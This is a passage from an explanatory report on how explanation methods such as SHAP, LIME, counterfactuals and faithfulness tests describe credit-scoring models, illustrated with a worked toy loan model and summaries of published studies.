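Another obstacle is that baseline Shapley needs a score for every combination of inputs, which means 8 scores for the loan model and more than a million for a model with 20 inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews shortcuts, such as sampling some of the combinations or orders at random. In the loan example, a tool that drew only the first two orders in the table would report 10 for income and 20 for postcode, which reverses their ranking. The values would still sum to 35, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

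Kernel SHAP, a shortcut from Lundberg and Lee's paper, uses LIME's fitting procedure with different weights. It forces the surrogate to match the model exactly for the applicant and the reference point, and calculates the other weights from Shapley's formula. For the loan model, the six remaining applications get equal weight, and the fit returns 20, 5 and 10. Other shortcuts use the structure of a particular type of model. For a model that is a weighted sum of unrelated inputs, for example, each SHAP value is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. A chart labelled "SHAP" could come from any of these methods, so a reader needs to know which one the lender used and how it filled in the omitted inputs.

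### Counterfactuals: a small change that reverses the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, doubted that surrogates would help the public. A surrogate's designer has to trade off how closely it fits the model, how easy it is to understand and how many cases it covers, and they saw no established way to explain its limits to a lay reader. They proposed instead giving people a single statement of what would have changed the outcome. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000.

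Finding such a statement is an optimisation problem. Given a case x and a desired output y′, the search looks for an altered case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the altered case's output is from the desired one, and d measures how far the altered case is from the original. The number λ sets the balance between them. When λ is small, the best solution changes almost nothing, so the search raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues repeat the search from several random starting points, partly because one run can get stuck and partly because different runs may find different useful answers.

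The result depends heavily on the measure of distance. They suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, meaning the median gap between people's values and the middle value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ widely on that input. Adding up plain differences, without squaring them, favours solutions that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to explain.

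Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for the changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, the search assigned students a "race" of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data allowed only 0 for white and 1 for Black. When they restricted race to those two values, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the recommended distance, the search changed only exam scores and, in some cases, race.

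Both Black students in Wachter and colleagues' table received counterfactuals in which they were white and had a higher exam score, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. None of the white students' counterfactuals mentioned race, even though the same network produced them. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual can show that an input mattered, but that an input may also matter when the counterfactual leaves it out.

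The loan model has the same problem. With yes/no inputs, the simplest measure of distance is the number of answers changed. Changing either income or postcode reverses the refusal, with scores of 25 and 35, but changing tenure does not. Income and postcode are therefore tied as the smallest change, and a tool that returns only one counterfactual, as VERDICT does, could leave out the postcode. Wachter and colleagues recommend providing several different counterfactuals, which would work here because there are only two. A model with hundreds of inputs may have far too many to read comfortably.

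### A true counterfactual can be bad advice

"The lender would have approved your application if your postcode had not been flagged" is a claim about the model. The prediction "If you move house, you will get the loan" requires much more to be true. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) sets out several of the extra assumptions the prediction needs.

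Counterfactual explanations rest partly on the assumption that people can act to change an input. Moving house and earning more each count as one change in the loan model, but one may be much harder than the other, and the model contains no information about how hard either is. Wachter and colleagues recognise that a counterfactual may name something the applicant cannot change, which is one of their reasons for offering several.

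Another difficulty is that actions often change more than one input. A counterfactual keeps everything else constant, but an applicant who raises their income by taking a new job also resets their job tenure. Suppose the loan model added 30 points for short tenure instead of 5. An applicant with a low income, a flagged postcode and a long-held job would score 50 and be refused. The counterfactual would correctly show that a higher income alone would lower the score to 20. But if the applicant took a better-paid job, the short tenure would raise the score back to 50, and the lender would refuse again.

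The advice also fails if the model changes before the person reapplies. If the lender lowered its limit from 50 to 35 while our original applicant was moving out of the flagged postcode, they would still be refused with their new score of 35, even though the counterfactual correctly described the first decision. Barocas and colleagues add that the model must be monotonic, meaning that further change in the same direction never makes things worse. Otherwise an applicant told that £45,000 would be enough could return with £50,000 and be refused. Nair and colleagues argue that lenders should build this property into their models wherever experts expect it, for instance by ensuring that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk.

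Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method contains no causal model of how one circumstance affects another. They defend the omission partly by arguing that causal models are hard to build and explain, and partly by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes. A wrong entry can be corrected without changing anything else in the applicant's life. The argument about mistakes works well for the misread payslip, where a language model recorded a well-paid applicant's income as low. If the applicant learned that the lender would have approved the loan at a higher income, they would know which record to challenge. So a counterfactual may be more useful for disputing a decision than for planning how to get a better one.

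### From numbers to reasons

A refused applicant rarely receives a table of attributions. The lender's software first turns the numbers into words. For the 55-point refusal, it could start from any of these results:

| Input | LIME, closest four applications | SHAP, against an applicant with none of the features | Effect of changing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 30 | 20 | Approval at 25 |
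| Short tenure | 5 | 5 | Refusal at 50 |
| Flagged postcode | 20 | 10 | Approval at 35 |

Many lenders use reason codes, which are short standard phrases linked to the model's inputs. A simple program selects the few attributions that raised the risk most and prints the stored phrase for each, largest first. From the SHAP column, it might print "income too low", "area of residence" and "length of employment".

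Each step loses information. The final list omits the sizes of the contributions, so it no longer shows that income counted for four times as much as tenure. It also omits the reference point needed to interpret those sizes. Most importantly for this applicant, the phrases present income and postcode as two separate faults, although the lender's model adds the extra 20 points only for people who have both. SHAP had already split the combined effect between the two inputs, and a list of single-input phrases can't show that they acted together. A lender could write a code for "low income together with area of residence", but someone would first have to know that the model used that combination.

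The number of reasons a program prints also matters. A list of three includes job tenure, which could not have changed the decision, while a list of one omits the postcode, which could have. In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must state their principal reasons in an adverse action notice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the official commentary, which requires those reasons to relate to factors the lender actually scored and does not allow the notice to leave out any principal reason. Sorting the attributions does not determine how many of them are principal reasons.

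Nair and colleagues apply the conversion to a larger model, a neural network with ten inputs that they trained on simulated credit card data. One applicant had a predicted default risk of 29.4 per cent, above the limit of 25 per cent. The reference point was a made-up applicant with a risk of 1.6 per cent. The age of the applicant's credit history accounted for 59.5 per cent of the gap between the two risks (measured in log-odds, a rescaled form of probability), and the number of credit inquiries in the past year for 31.2 per cent. The number of inquiries over two years accounted for only 5.7 per cent. The researchers suspected that the model had split the effect of inquiries between two inputs that measure much the same thing, so they combined them. The resulting explanation consisted of two reasons, a short credit history and too many inquiries.

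Combining inputs makes the attributions more sensible but makes the notice harder to word. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, group a borrower's card balance, credit limit and utilisation (the share of the limit in use) because any two of them determine the third. A large value for the group does not establish whether the notice should mention a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. The choice matters because applicants may be able to pay off a balance but cannot set their own limit. Sudjianto and Burakov also find that the leading reason can change depending on which applicants are used for comparison.

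Counterfactuals lose less meaning when put into words, because they are already statements about an outcome. Wachter and colleagues generate their sentences automatically by listing only the inputs that changed and the result. Each sentence keeps its condition, so an investigator can rerun the model to check it. The phrase "area of residence" gives the investigator nothing definite to test because it states no condition. A language model could turn the same phrases into a more fluent letter, but it might also add reasons that the explanation tool did not produce.

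A more detailed explanation isn't necessarily a better one. *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management* (Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues, 2021) applied LIME to loans from the American platform Lending Club and put its lists of top ten factors into words. For one borrower, the paper explains that two facts pushed the prediction towards "Fully Paid": total payments of $18,127.90, which exceeded $13,550.68, and the absence of any recoveries, meaning money collected after the lender has written off a loan. Both facts exist only after a borrower has received the loan, so the model could not have assessed a new applicant this way. For a developer, this is a sign that information about the outcome has leaked into the training data. The paper also misleadingly describes the $13,550.68 cut-off as a value the model used in its decision. LIME's software by default divides numerical inputs into ranges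 based on the training data, so the figure probably came from the explanation tool.

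## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Anyone who has the loan formula can check an explanation of a refusal against it. An explanation of a black-box model can't be checked this way, because people don't know how the model reached its score, which is why they need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who do not understand a model cannot judge whether an explanation matches it, so their ratings measure only how plausible the explanation seems. Comparing the explanation with good reasons for the correct answer does not test faithfulness either, because a model can be wrong, or right for bad reasons, and a faithful explanation has to show that.

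An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

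Researchers test explanations indirectly. An explanation implies something about how the model will behave, so a tester can change the inputs, or the model itself, and see whether the implication holds.

### Delete the cited inputs, or keep only those

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out two tests for explanations that pick out some of the inputs as the reasons. If R stands for the cited inputs and f(x) for the model's score in case x, then

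comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is better because deleting the real reasons should lower the score a lot. Low sufficiency is also better, despite the name, because the real reasons alone should reproduce most of the score.

For the loan model, deleting an input can mean setting it to "no". The refused applicant scores 55, and two possible pairs of reasons give these results:

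| Reasons cited | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and postcode | 50 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Income and tenure | 35 | 20 | 20 | 35 |

The tests rank the pairs in opposite orders. Income and postcode, the combination that led to the refusal, score better on sufficiency. Income and tenure score better on comprehensiveness, although tenure could not have changed the decision. This is because deleting the low income already removes the 20 points for the combination, so deleting the postcode flag as well has no further effect, whereas deleting the short tenure removes another five points. Comprehensiveness is also 30 for income alone, so adding the postcode to an explanation does not improve its score on this test.

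The result also depends on which output the tester measures. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, comprehensiveness is 1 for both pairs. Sufficiency is then 0 for the income and postcode pair, and 1 for the income and tenure pair, so the tests no longer conflict.

DeYoung and colleagues applied their tests to seven collections of text in which people had marked the passages that supported the right answer. This let them compare faithfulness with plausibility. On film reviews, they ranked words by "attention", the weights that some neural networks give to parts of a text. This ranking matched the human markings better than LIME's did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure with a maximum of 1. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129. Randomly chosen words scored 0.058.

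On one collection of short sentence pairs, the random words included as a check did better than attention on sufficiency (0.487 against 0.583, where lower is better) and only slightly worse on comprehensiveness (0.081 against 0.105, where higher is better). Attention may have been a poor guide to which words that model relied on. Or the test may have been at fault, because cutting any words from such short sentences may have disrupted the model's predictions.

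Deleting words often leaves text unlike anything in the model's training data, so the score may fall because the input is unfamiliar, not because the deleted words mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness so that a deletion test counts only if the model's training covered such altered inputs. The loan model avoids the problem because "no" is an ordinary answer. Another method, ROAR, retrains the model after deleting the inputs, but this tests a different model from the one that made the decision.

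Retraining a model can change how its explanations score on a faithfulness test. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without an extra term meant to reduce stereotyping. The term didn't change the model's accuracy or measured fairness, but it worsened the sufficiency of the model's SHAP explanations in all five training runs. A version of the term built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. A lender that retrains its credit model should therefore test the explanations again, even if the new model is just as accurate.

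### Predict what a change will do

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the list of cited inputs, not the size of each attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test that uses the sizes:

infidelity = average of [ φ·u − ( f(x) − f(x − u) ) ]²

Here u is a change to the inputs, φ·u is the fall in the score that the attributions predict, and f(x) − f(x − u) is the actual fall. With yes/no inputs, the predicted fall is the sum of the attributions for the inputs the tester switches to "no". Lower values of the measure are better, and zero is perfect.

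For the refused applicant, the attributions from LIME (using the four closest applications) and SHAP compare with the model's behaviour as follows:

| Inputs switched to "no" | Actual fall | LIME's prediction | SHAP's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Tenure | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Postcode | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| All three | 35 | 55 | 35 |

If the tester switches one input at a time, LIME's infidelity is 0 and SHAP's is about 67. If the tester switches all three inputs together, LIME's is 400 and SHAP's is 0.

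Yeh and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. Attributions equal to each input's separate effect do best when the tester removes one input at a time. Shapley values do best when the tester removes groups of inputs with the weights from Shapley's formula, and the model's slope does best when the changes are very small. The tester's choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best.

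A badly chosen change can let almost any attribution pass the test. If the tester only ever switches all three inputs together, an attribution that assigns all 35 points to job tenure also gets a perfect score of zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods whose values always sum to the total difference pass this kind of test trivially.

### Scramble the model, or plant the answer

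In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that explain an image classifier by marking the pixels that mattered. They changed the model instead of the inputs, because a map of what a network has learned should look different once that learning is gone. Starting from the output end, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels.

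When the model's weights were random, maps from Gradients and GradCAM changed, but maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. The maps that barely changed resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Such maps probably look convincing because people expect an explanation to pick out the object.

The same check would expose a lender that sent every refused applicant the same list of reasons. A tester could swap the roles of postcode and tenure in the loan formula, so that the 20 points went to low income combined with short tenure. If the letters still gave the same reasons in the same order, they could not be explaining the formula.

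Passing this check proves little, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong. Failing it may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task, and both Guided BackProp and plain gradients passed its redesigned version of the check.

The redesign used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew which object a good map should highlight. Building in a known cause makes it possible to check explanations against it, but only for that model. A method that finds the right object in an artificial image may still misdescribe a lender's neural network.

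In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tried four faithfulness tests, including infidelity, on explanations they knew to be faithful. They trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images. A tree's route to a prediction is readable, so they could build each explanation from the pixels the tree had checked. All four tests should have given perfect scores, but even the best result was 30 per cent away from the perfect value.

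Their answer key is open to question. The route through a tree shows which pixels the tree checked but not how much each one counted, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues took each pixel's importance from a statistic used to build the tree. Infidelity, however, scores an attribution by how well it predicts changes in the model's output. Some of the error may come from this mismatch.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) offers a less demanding standard, called diagnosticity: the probability that a test ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Measuring it still requires knowing in advance which explanation in each pair is more faithful. The study compared explanations with random ones, which makes the comparison easy.

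### Why good tests can disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega call two tests "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model and case, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. The loan model is an example for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The paper also proves it for infidelity, using an invented model with four yes/no inputs and three competing attributions. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness treat the two inputs with the largest numbers in each attribution as the cited reasons.

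| Attribution to the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution wins one test, so a vendor could truthfully advertise any of them as the most faithful.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices a tester has to make: which altered cases to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and how to combine the results into one number (the aggregation). Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison and rewards a large fall in the score. Infidelity can make many comparisons, rewards accurate predictions and averages the squared errors. They rewrite eight published tests in these terms. Their scheme does not cover tests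 that alter the model, such as by scrambling or retraining it.

The tests in the loan example disagree even though every score is exact, so more accurate measurement would not make them agree. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list such as "income, postcode" does not specify the claim. It could mean that the score depended on those inputs, which comprehensiveness checks, or that they were enough to produce it, which sufficiency checks. In their view, the explanation's purpose has to determine which claim matters, and anyone who picks a test must use that purpose to justify the choices made in the test.

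Jacovi and Goldberg had made a related point in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, calling the usual requirement "vague and incomplete". They consider classifiers with two parts, one that highlights words in a text and another that classifies the text from those words alone. Under the usual definition the highlights are faithful, because the second part had no other input. But the first part could determine the answer itself and signal it through its choice of words to highlight, for instance by highlighting the start of a good review and the end of a bad one.

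To see whether this was possible in practice, they trained a separate program to guess such classifiers' decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On one task with two possible answers, it was right up to 62.8 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. This doesn't prove that the classifiers used such a code, but the usual definition would not rule it out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want readers' understanding of an explanation to match the model.

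### Which test suits a refusal notice?

Shanklin and colleagues try out their approach on US adverse action notices. They examine Nair and colleagues' procedure, which reports the inputs with the largest baseline Shapley (B-Shap) values.

They show that, for a notice of fixed length, this is mathematically the same as choosing the notice that scores highest on a particular faithfulness test. The test replaces groups of the applicant's inputs with those of a reference applicant, weighting the groups by Shapley's formula. It then calculates the correlation between the fall in the score and the share of the notice's reasons that the group contains. For the loan model, with a reference applicant who has none of the three features, the possible two-reason notices score as follows:

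- Income and postcode: 0.74
- Income and tenure: 0.44
- Tenure and postcode: −0.15

B-Shap therefore picks income and postcode, which is the right pair for this refusal.

Shanklin and colleagues then ask which of the procedure's choices the setting can justify, and find the most support for a reference point close to the approval limit. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and is meant to show applicants where they fell short. One method in the official commentary compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference point, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant, with a favourable value for every input.

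The difference can change the whole notice. In the loan model, the approved applicant closest to the limit has a low income, a short job tenure and no postcode flag, and scores 35. With that applicant as the reference, B-Shap attributes the entire 20-point difference in score to the postcode, so the notice would list no other reason.

The setting does not determine how to treat inputs that act together. Splitting their joint effect avoids counting the same points twice, but it can leave important reasons off a short list. Suppose short tenure added 15 points to the loan score instead of 5. The applicant would score 65, and B-Shap would assign 20 points to income, 15 to tenure and 10 to postcode. A notice giving two reasons would name income and tenure and omit postcode, even though the lender would approve the applicant without the postcode flag, at 45 points, and would still refuse without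 the short tenure, at 50.

Shanklin and colleagues give a similar example in which a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk only in combination. If the credit-use figure were wrong, an applicant who received B-Shap's two-reason notice would have no cause to check it, although correcting it would help more than changing either factor listed on the notice.

Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work. If a lender adds a penalty when either of two problems is present, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing one, so the ranking assigns no effect to either. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat joint effects. They also leave justifying the assessment and the aggregation to future work, and they take the number of reasons as given. Even this detailed case study firmly supports only one of the choices in the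 test, the reference point.

### Are the tests reliable enough to use?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They point out that a lender using such a metric asks people to trust the model, the explanation tool and the metric itself. Researchers have reported similar problems with tests for language models. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026), two tests disagreed on about 48 per cent of the cases in one dataset. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), another test performed worse than chance when checked against human labels.

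Jacovi and Goldberg also see flaws in the tests, but they conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" and so prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They identify assumptions behind the tests that rarely hold exactly. One is that models which make the same decisions reason in the same way, yet the loan scorecard and the equivalent rule list reach identical decisions by different steps. Another is that inputs contribute independently, which is false of income and postcode. Critics can therefore nearly always find a case in which an explanation method fails.

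Their proposal needs a trustworthy way to measure degrees of faithfulness, which they leave for other researchers to find. The sceptics are right that nobody has found one that works in general. But the tests often check different claims, so disagreement between them is weaker evidence against them than it first appears. An overall faithfulness score from a vendor means very little unless the vendor says what it compared and what it counted as success. A single counterfactual, such as the one about the postcode flag, is much easier to check, because an ombudsman with access to the model can rerun the case.

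## How often do these tools misdescribe the model, and who chooses the explanation?

A refused applicant usually has only the explanation tool's output, though an ombudsman who can rerun the case may not need the tool. No single figure shows how often the output is wrong, because researchers judge the tools by different standards. Some compare explanations with the process that generated the data, and others compare explanations of several equally accurate models. Others check whether an explanation predicts what the model does when an input changes, which is the most direct test of whether the tool has misdescribed the model. A tool can do badly by any of these standards without anyone intending to mislead.

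### Inputs that rise and fall together

In a 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested attribution methods to isolate one assumption behind them, that a model's inputs vary independently. They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 cases and 50 inputs. In one dataset the inputs were unrelated, and in the other most were weakly related, with a typical correlation of about 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

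In both datasets the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so the researchers knew how much each input mattered. They trained four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and used SHAP, LIME and two other methods to rank the inputs. They then compared these rankings with the true one, using a measure that equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

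With unrelated inputs, agreement was close to 1. With related inputs, the median was usually between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, an input that was truly among the three most important dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no influence moved up.

The true ranking describes the data, not the trained models, so these figures don't measure faithfulness. For example, loan amount and monthly repayment tend to rise together, so a model might predict defaults almost equally well from either. If the loan amount caused defaults but the model had learned to use the repayment, a faithful explanation would name the repayment, and this test would count that as a mistake. The results therefore mix the tools' errors with differences between the models and the data. They are still a good reason not to treat a tool's ranking as a list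 of what makes borrowers default.

### Would a retrained model give the same reasons?

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) examined what happens to explanations when a lender retrains its model. They used records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan to train 100 models to predict default in the following month. The models differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Accuracy stayed at about 79.5 per cent. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked 79 inputs by the total size of their SHAP values across all accounts.

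The top of the ranking was stable, with the customer's credit limit first for 96 models and second for the other four. Ranks in the middle were unstable; for example, the input recording whether the customer was using revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. More than half of the accounts were using revolving credit that month, so the instability was not due to a lack of examples.

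Lin and Wang also report an overall agreement of 0.9775 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is inflated by inputs that were almost certain to rank at the bottom. For example, an eight-month payment delay in April, which ranked last for all 100 models, applied to only two of the 30,000 accounts.

The SHAP ranks may have been unstable because the models themselves differed. If one model relies on August's revolving credit and another does not, faithful explanations of the two must differ. Lin and Wang had no independent account of how each model worked, so they could not distinguish a change in the model from an error in the explanation.

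The distinction may not matter much to an applicant, because the reasons in a refusal letter could depend on a random number even if every letter were faithful. The overall ranking is also a poor guide to any one letter, since an input that ranks 30th across all accounts may be the main reason for a particular refusal. Lin and Wang recommend extra scrutiny before a lender cites an input with an unstable rank to a customer.

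### Effects in the model and effects in the world

Researchers often use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. One of these papers claimed to have found what actually drives hotel guests' satisfaction.

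Ragodos and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data in which each input had a known, constant effect. The tools usually failed to match the true effects, and could even be wrong about whether an input raised or lowered the outcome. The mismatch got worse as the number of inputs grew, and remained even when the model predicted well and the inputs were unrelated to one another.

This seems to contradict the near-perfect scores that Cickovic and Serafino found for unrelated inputs, probably because they compared overall rankings, whereas a single person's SHAP value depends on how far that person is from the average. Suppose every extra £1,000 of income lowers an applicant's risk score by one point, and the average income is £30,000. SHAP gives income a value of +10 for an applicant who earns £20,000 and −10 for one who earns £40,000. Both values are correct, but a researcher who read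 the sign of the +10 as the direction of the effect would wrongly conclude that higher incomes raise risk.

Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the person's distance from the average. In this example, that gives −1 point per £1,000 for both applicants, which is the true effect. The correction helped in their tests but did not remove the problem. They advise researchers to use explanations only to suggest hypotheses, and to test those hypotheses by other means.

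### What a SHAP value cannot reveal about a change

A refused applicant may ask what would happen if their circumstances changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many models, SHAP values are not a reliable way to answer that question.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if its values and the reference score add up to the model's output. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the value it would have if its own effect were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which people often use with neural networks.

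Even a model whose only input is income shows the problem. The applicant earns £20,000, the reference applicant earns £40,000, and the lender again refuses anyone who scores 50 or more.

| Income | Risk score from model A | Risk score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (the applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| £25,000 | 42.5 | 60 |
| £40,000 (the reference) | 20 | 20 |

Under both models, income gets a value of 30, which is the whole difference between the two people. A pay rise of £5,000 would get the applicant a loan under model A and a worse score under model B. The value of 30 doesn't show which model the lender uses.

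The theorem shows that such pairs always exist, because for any attribution value and any way the score might respond to small changes in the input, some model has both. So someone who knows only the attribution cannot count on doing better than a coin toss at predicting whether the score would go up or down. More exactly, the lowest chance, across models, of answering correctly when the truth is "up" and the lowest chance when it is "down" add up to no more than 1, which is what random guessing achieves.

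The theorem has two conditions:

- The input must be able to take a range of values around the applicant's own, and the reference data must include values outside the range in question.
- The model must come from a family flexible enough to bend as model B does. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

The theorem therefore does not apply to the report's main loan model, whose inputs have only two values each, or to a model known to be a plain weighted sum, for which the usual methods give the right answer. A lender could also avoid the theorem by building a model in which a higher income never raises the risk score, as Nair and colleagues recommend, because that would exclude model B.

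Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a result about the worst-case model might not matter much in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications. They then used each explanation method to judge, for individual cases, whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but the researchers saw no way to know in advance when they would work. On images, every method was close to guessing.

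People use SHAP to predict the effect of a change, although it measures a person's difference from a reference point and is not meant to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a trial's survival results.

They advise settling on a question first, then running the model on enough altered cases to answer it. In one example, they ask whether a 5 per cent change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1 per cent, for a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. For ten inputs that change together, about 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single input needs five runs.

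### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Some applicants do not want to change anything, because they think the lender made a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the popular methods give these applicants little help. The paper distinguishes two ways in which a refusal can be wrong. The applicant might have repaid the loan, or the model might have put the applicant's risk above the lender's limit when their true details imply a risk below it.

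An explanation can suggest a mistake by clashing with common sense. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved an almost identical applicant. If the two people deserve the same treatment, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. Similarly, LIME might indicate that a higher income raises the risk score for people like the applicant. If that makes no sense and LIME's formula fits the model well enough, the model's estimates must be wrong for some similar people, but not necessarily for this applicant.

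Freiesleben and colleagues prove results of this kind for counterfactuals, for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes. In each case, even a sound intuition shows only that the model makes an error on some case close to the applicant's. Most models make some errors, so a lender would have little reason to reverse the refusal.

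They recommend looking instead for evidence about the applicant's own case. This could be a mistake in the file that would reverse the decision if corrected, such as the misread payslip. It could also be relevant information that the model does not use, such as a relative's promise to guarantee the loan repayments.

They also count disagreement among equally good models as evidence. If the lender trained 100 such models and 30 approved the applicant, at least 30 of the models were wrong, whichever decision was right. This evidence seems weaker than the other two kinds because the lender could point to the 70 models that refused. It would be more persuasive if the models were split almost evenly.

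*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also finds counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. In the case of the misread payslip, either a higher income or an unflagged postcode would have reversed the refusal, so a tool that gave only the postcode would not have prompted the applicant to check the income. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to see the data the lender used and to be able to try other values in the model. Seeing the recorded income would expose the mistake, whichever counterfactual the tool gave.

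However, their argument against explanations depends on the applicant's complaint. They deliberately set aside challenges to the lender's principles and ask only whether the lender judged the applicant correctly by its own standards. An applicant who objects to any use of postcodes does not need to show that the risk score was inaccurate. A counterfactual showing that the lender would have approved the application without the postcode flag is direct evidence for that complaint.

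### One refusal, several correct explanations

Even when a tool makes no mistake, somebody has to choose its settings. The effect of changing the reference point is the easiest to work out by hand. The table gives the SHAP values for the same 55-point refusal, using each of three applicants whom the lender would have approved as the reference point.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Low income | Short tenure | Flagged postcode |
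|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 20 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Low income only | 30 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Flagged postcode only | 20 | 30 | 5 | 0 |

The explanation changes with the applicant chosen for comparison, even though the model, the application and the decision stay the same. The leading reason is income when the comparison is with an applicant who has none of the features. It becomes the postcode when the comparison is with someone who also has a low income, because income is then no longer a reason. When the comparison is with someone from a flagged postcode, the postcode is no longer a reason and income accounts for nearly everything.

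A lender could defend any of these comparisons. An applicant with no risk factors is a natural standard. Comparing this applicant with people on similar incomes shows what separates them from low-paid people who got loans, and comparing them with people from similar areas shows what separates them from successful applicants in flagged postcodes.

A lender that did not want to discuss postcodes would have reason to choose the last row. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Explaining Explainability*, a white paper from the German financial research institute SAFE. Their example is an invented applicant, Alice, whose credit score is 720 against an average of 650. A bank could choose reference data that made the effect of her gender on that score look smaller.

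### When the lender chooses

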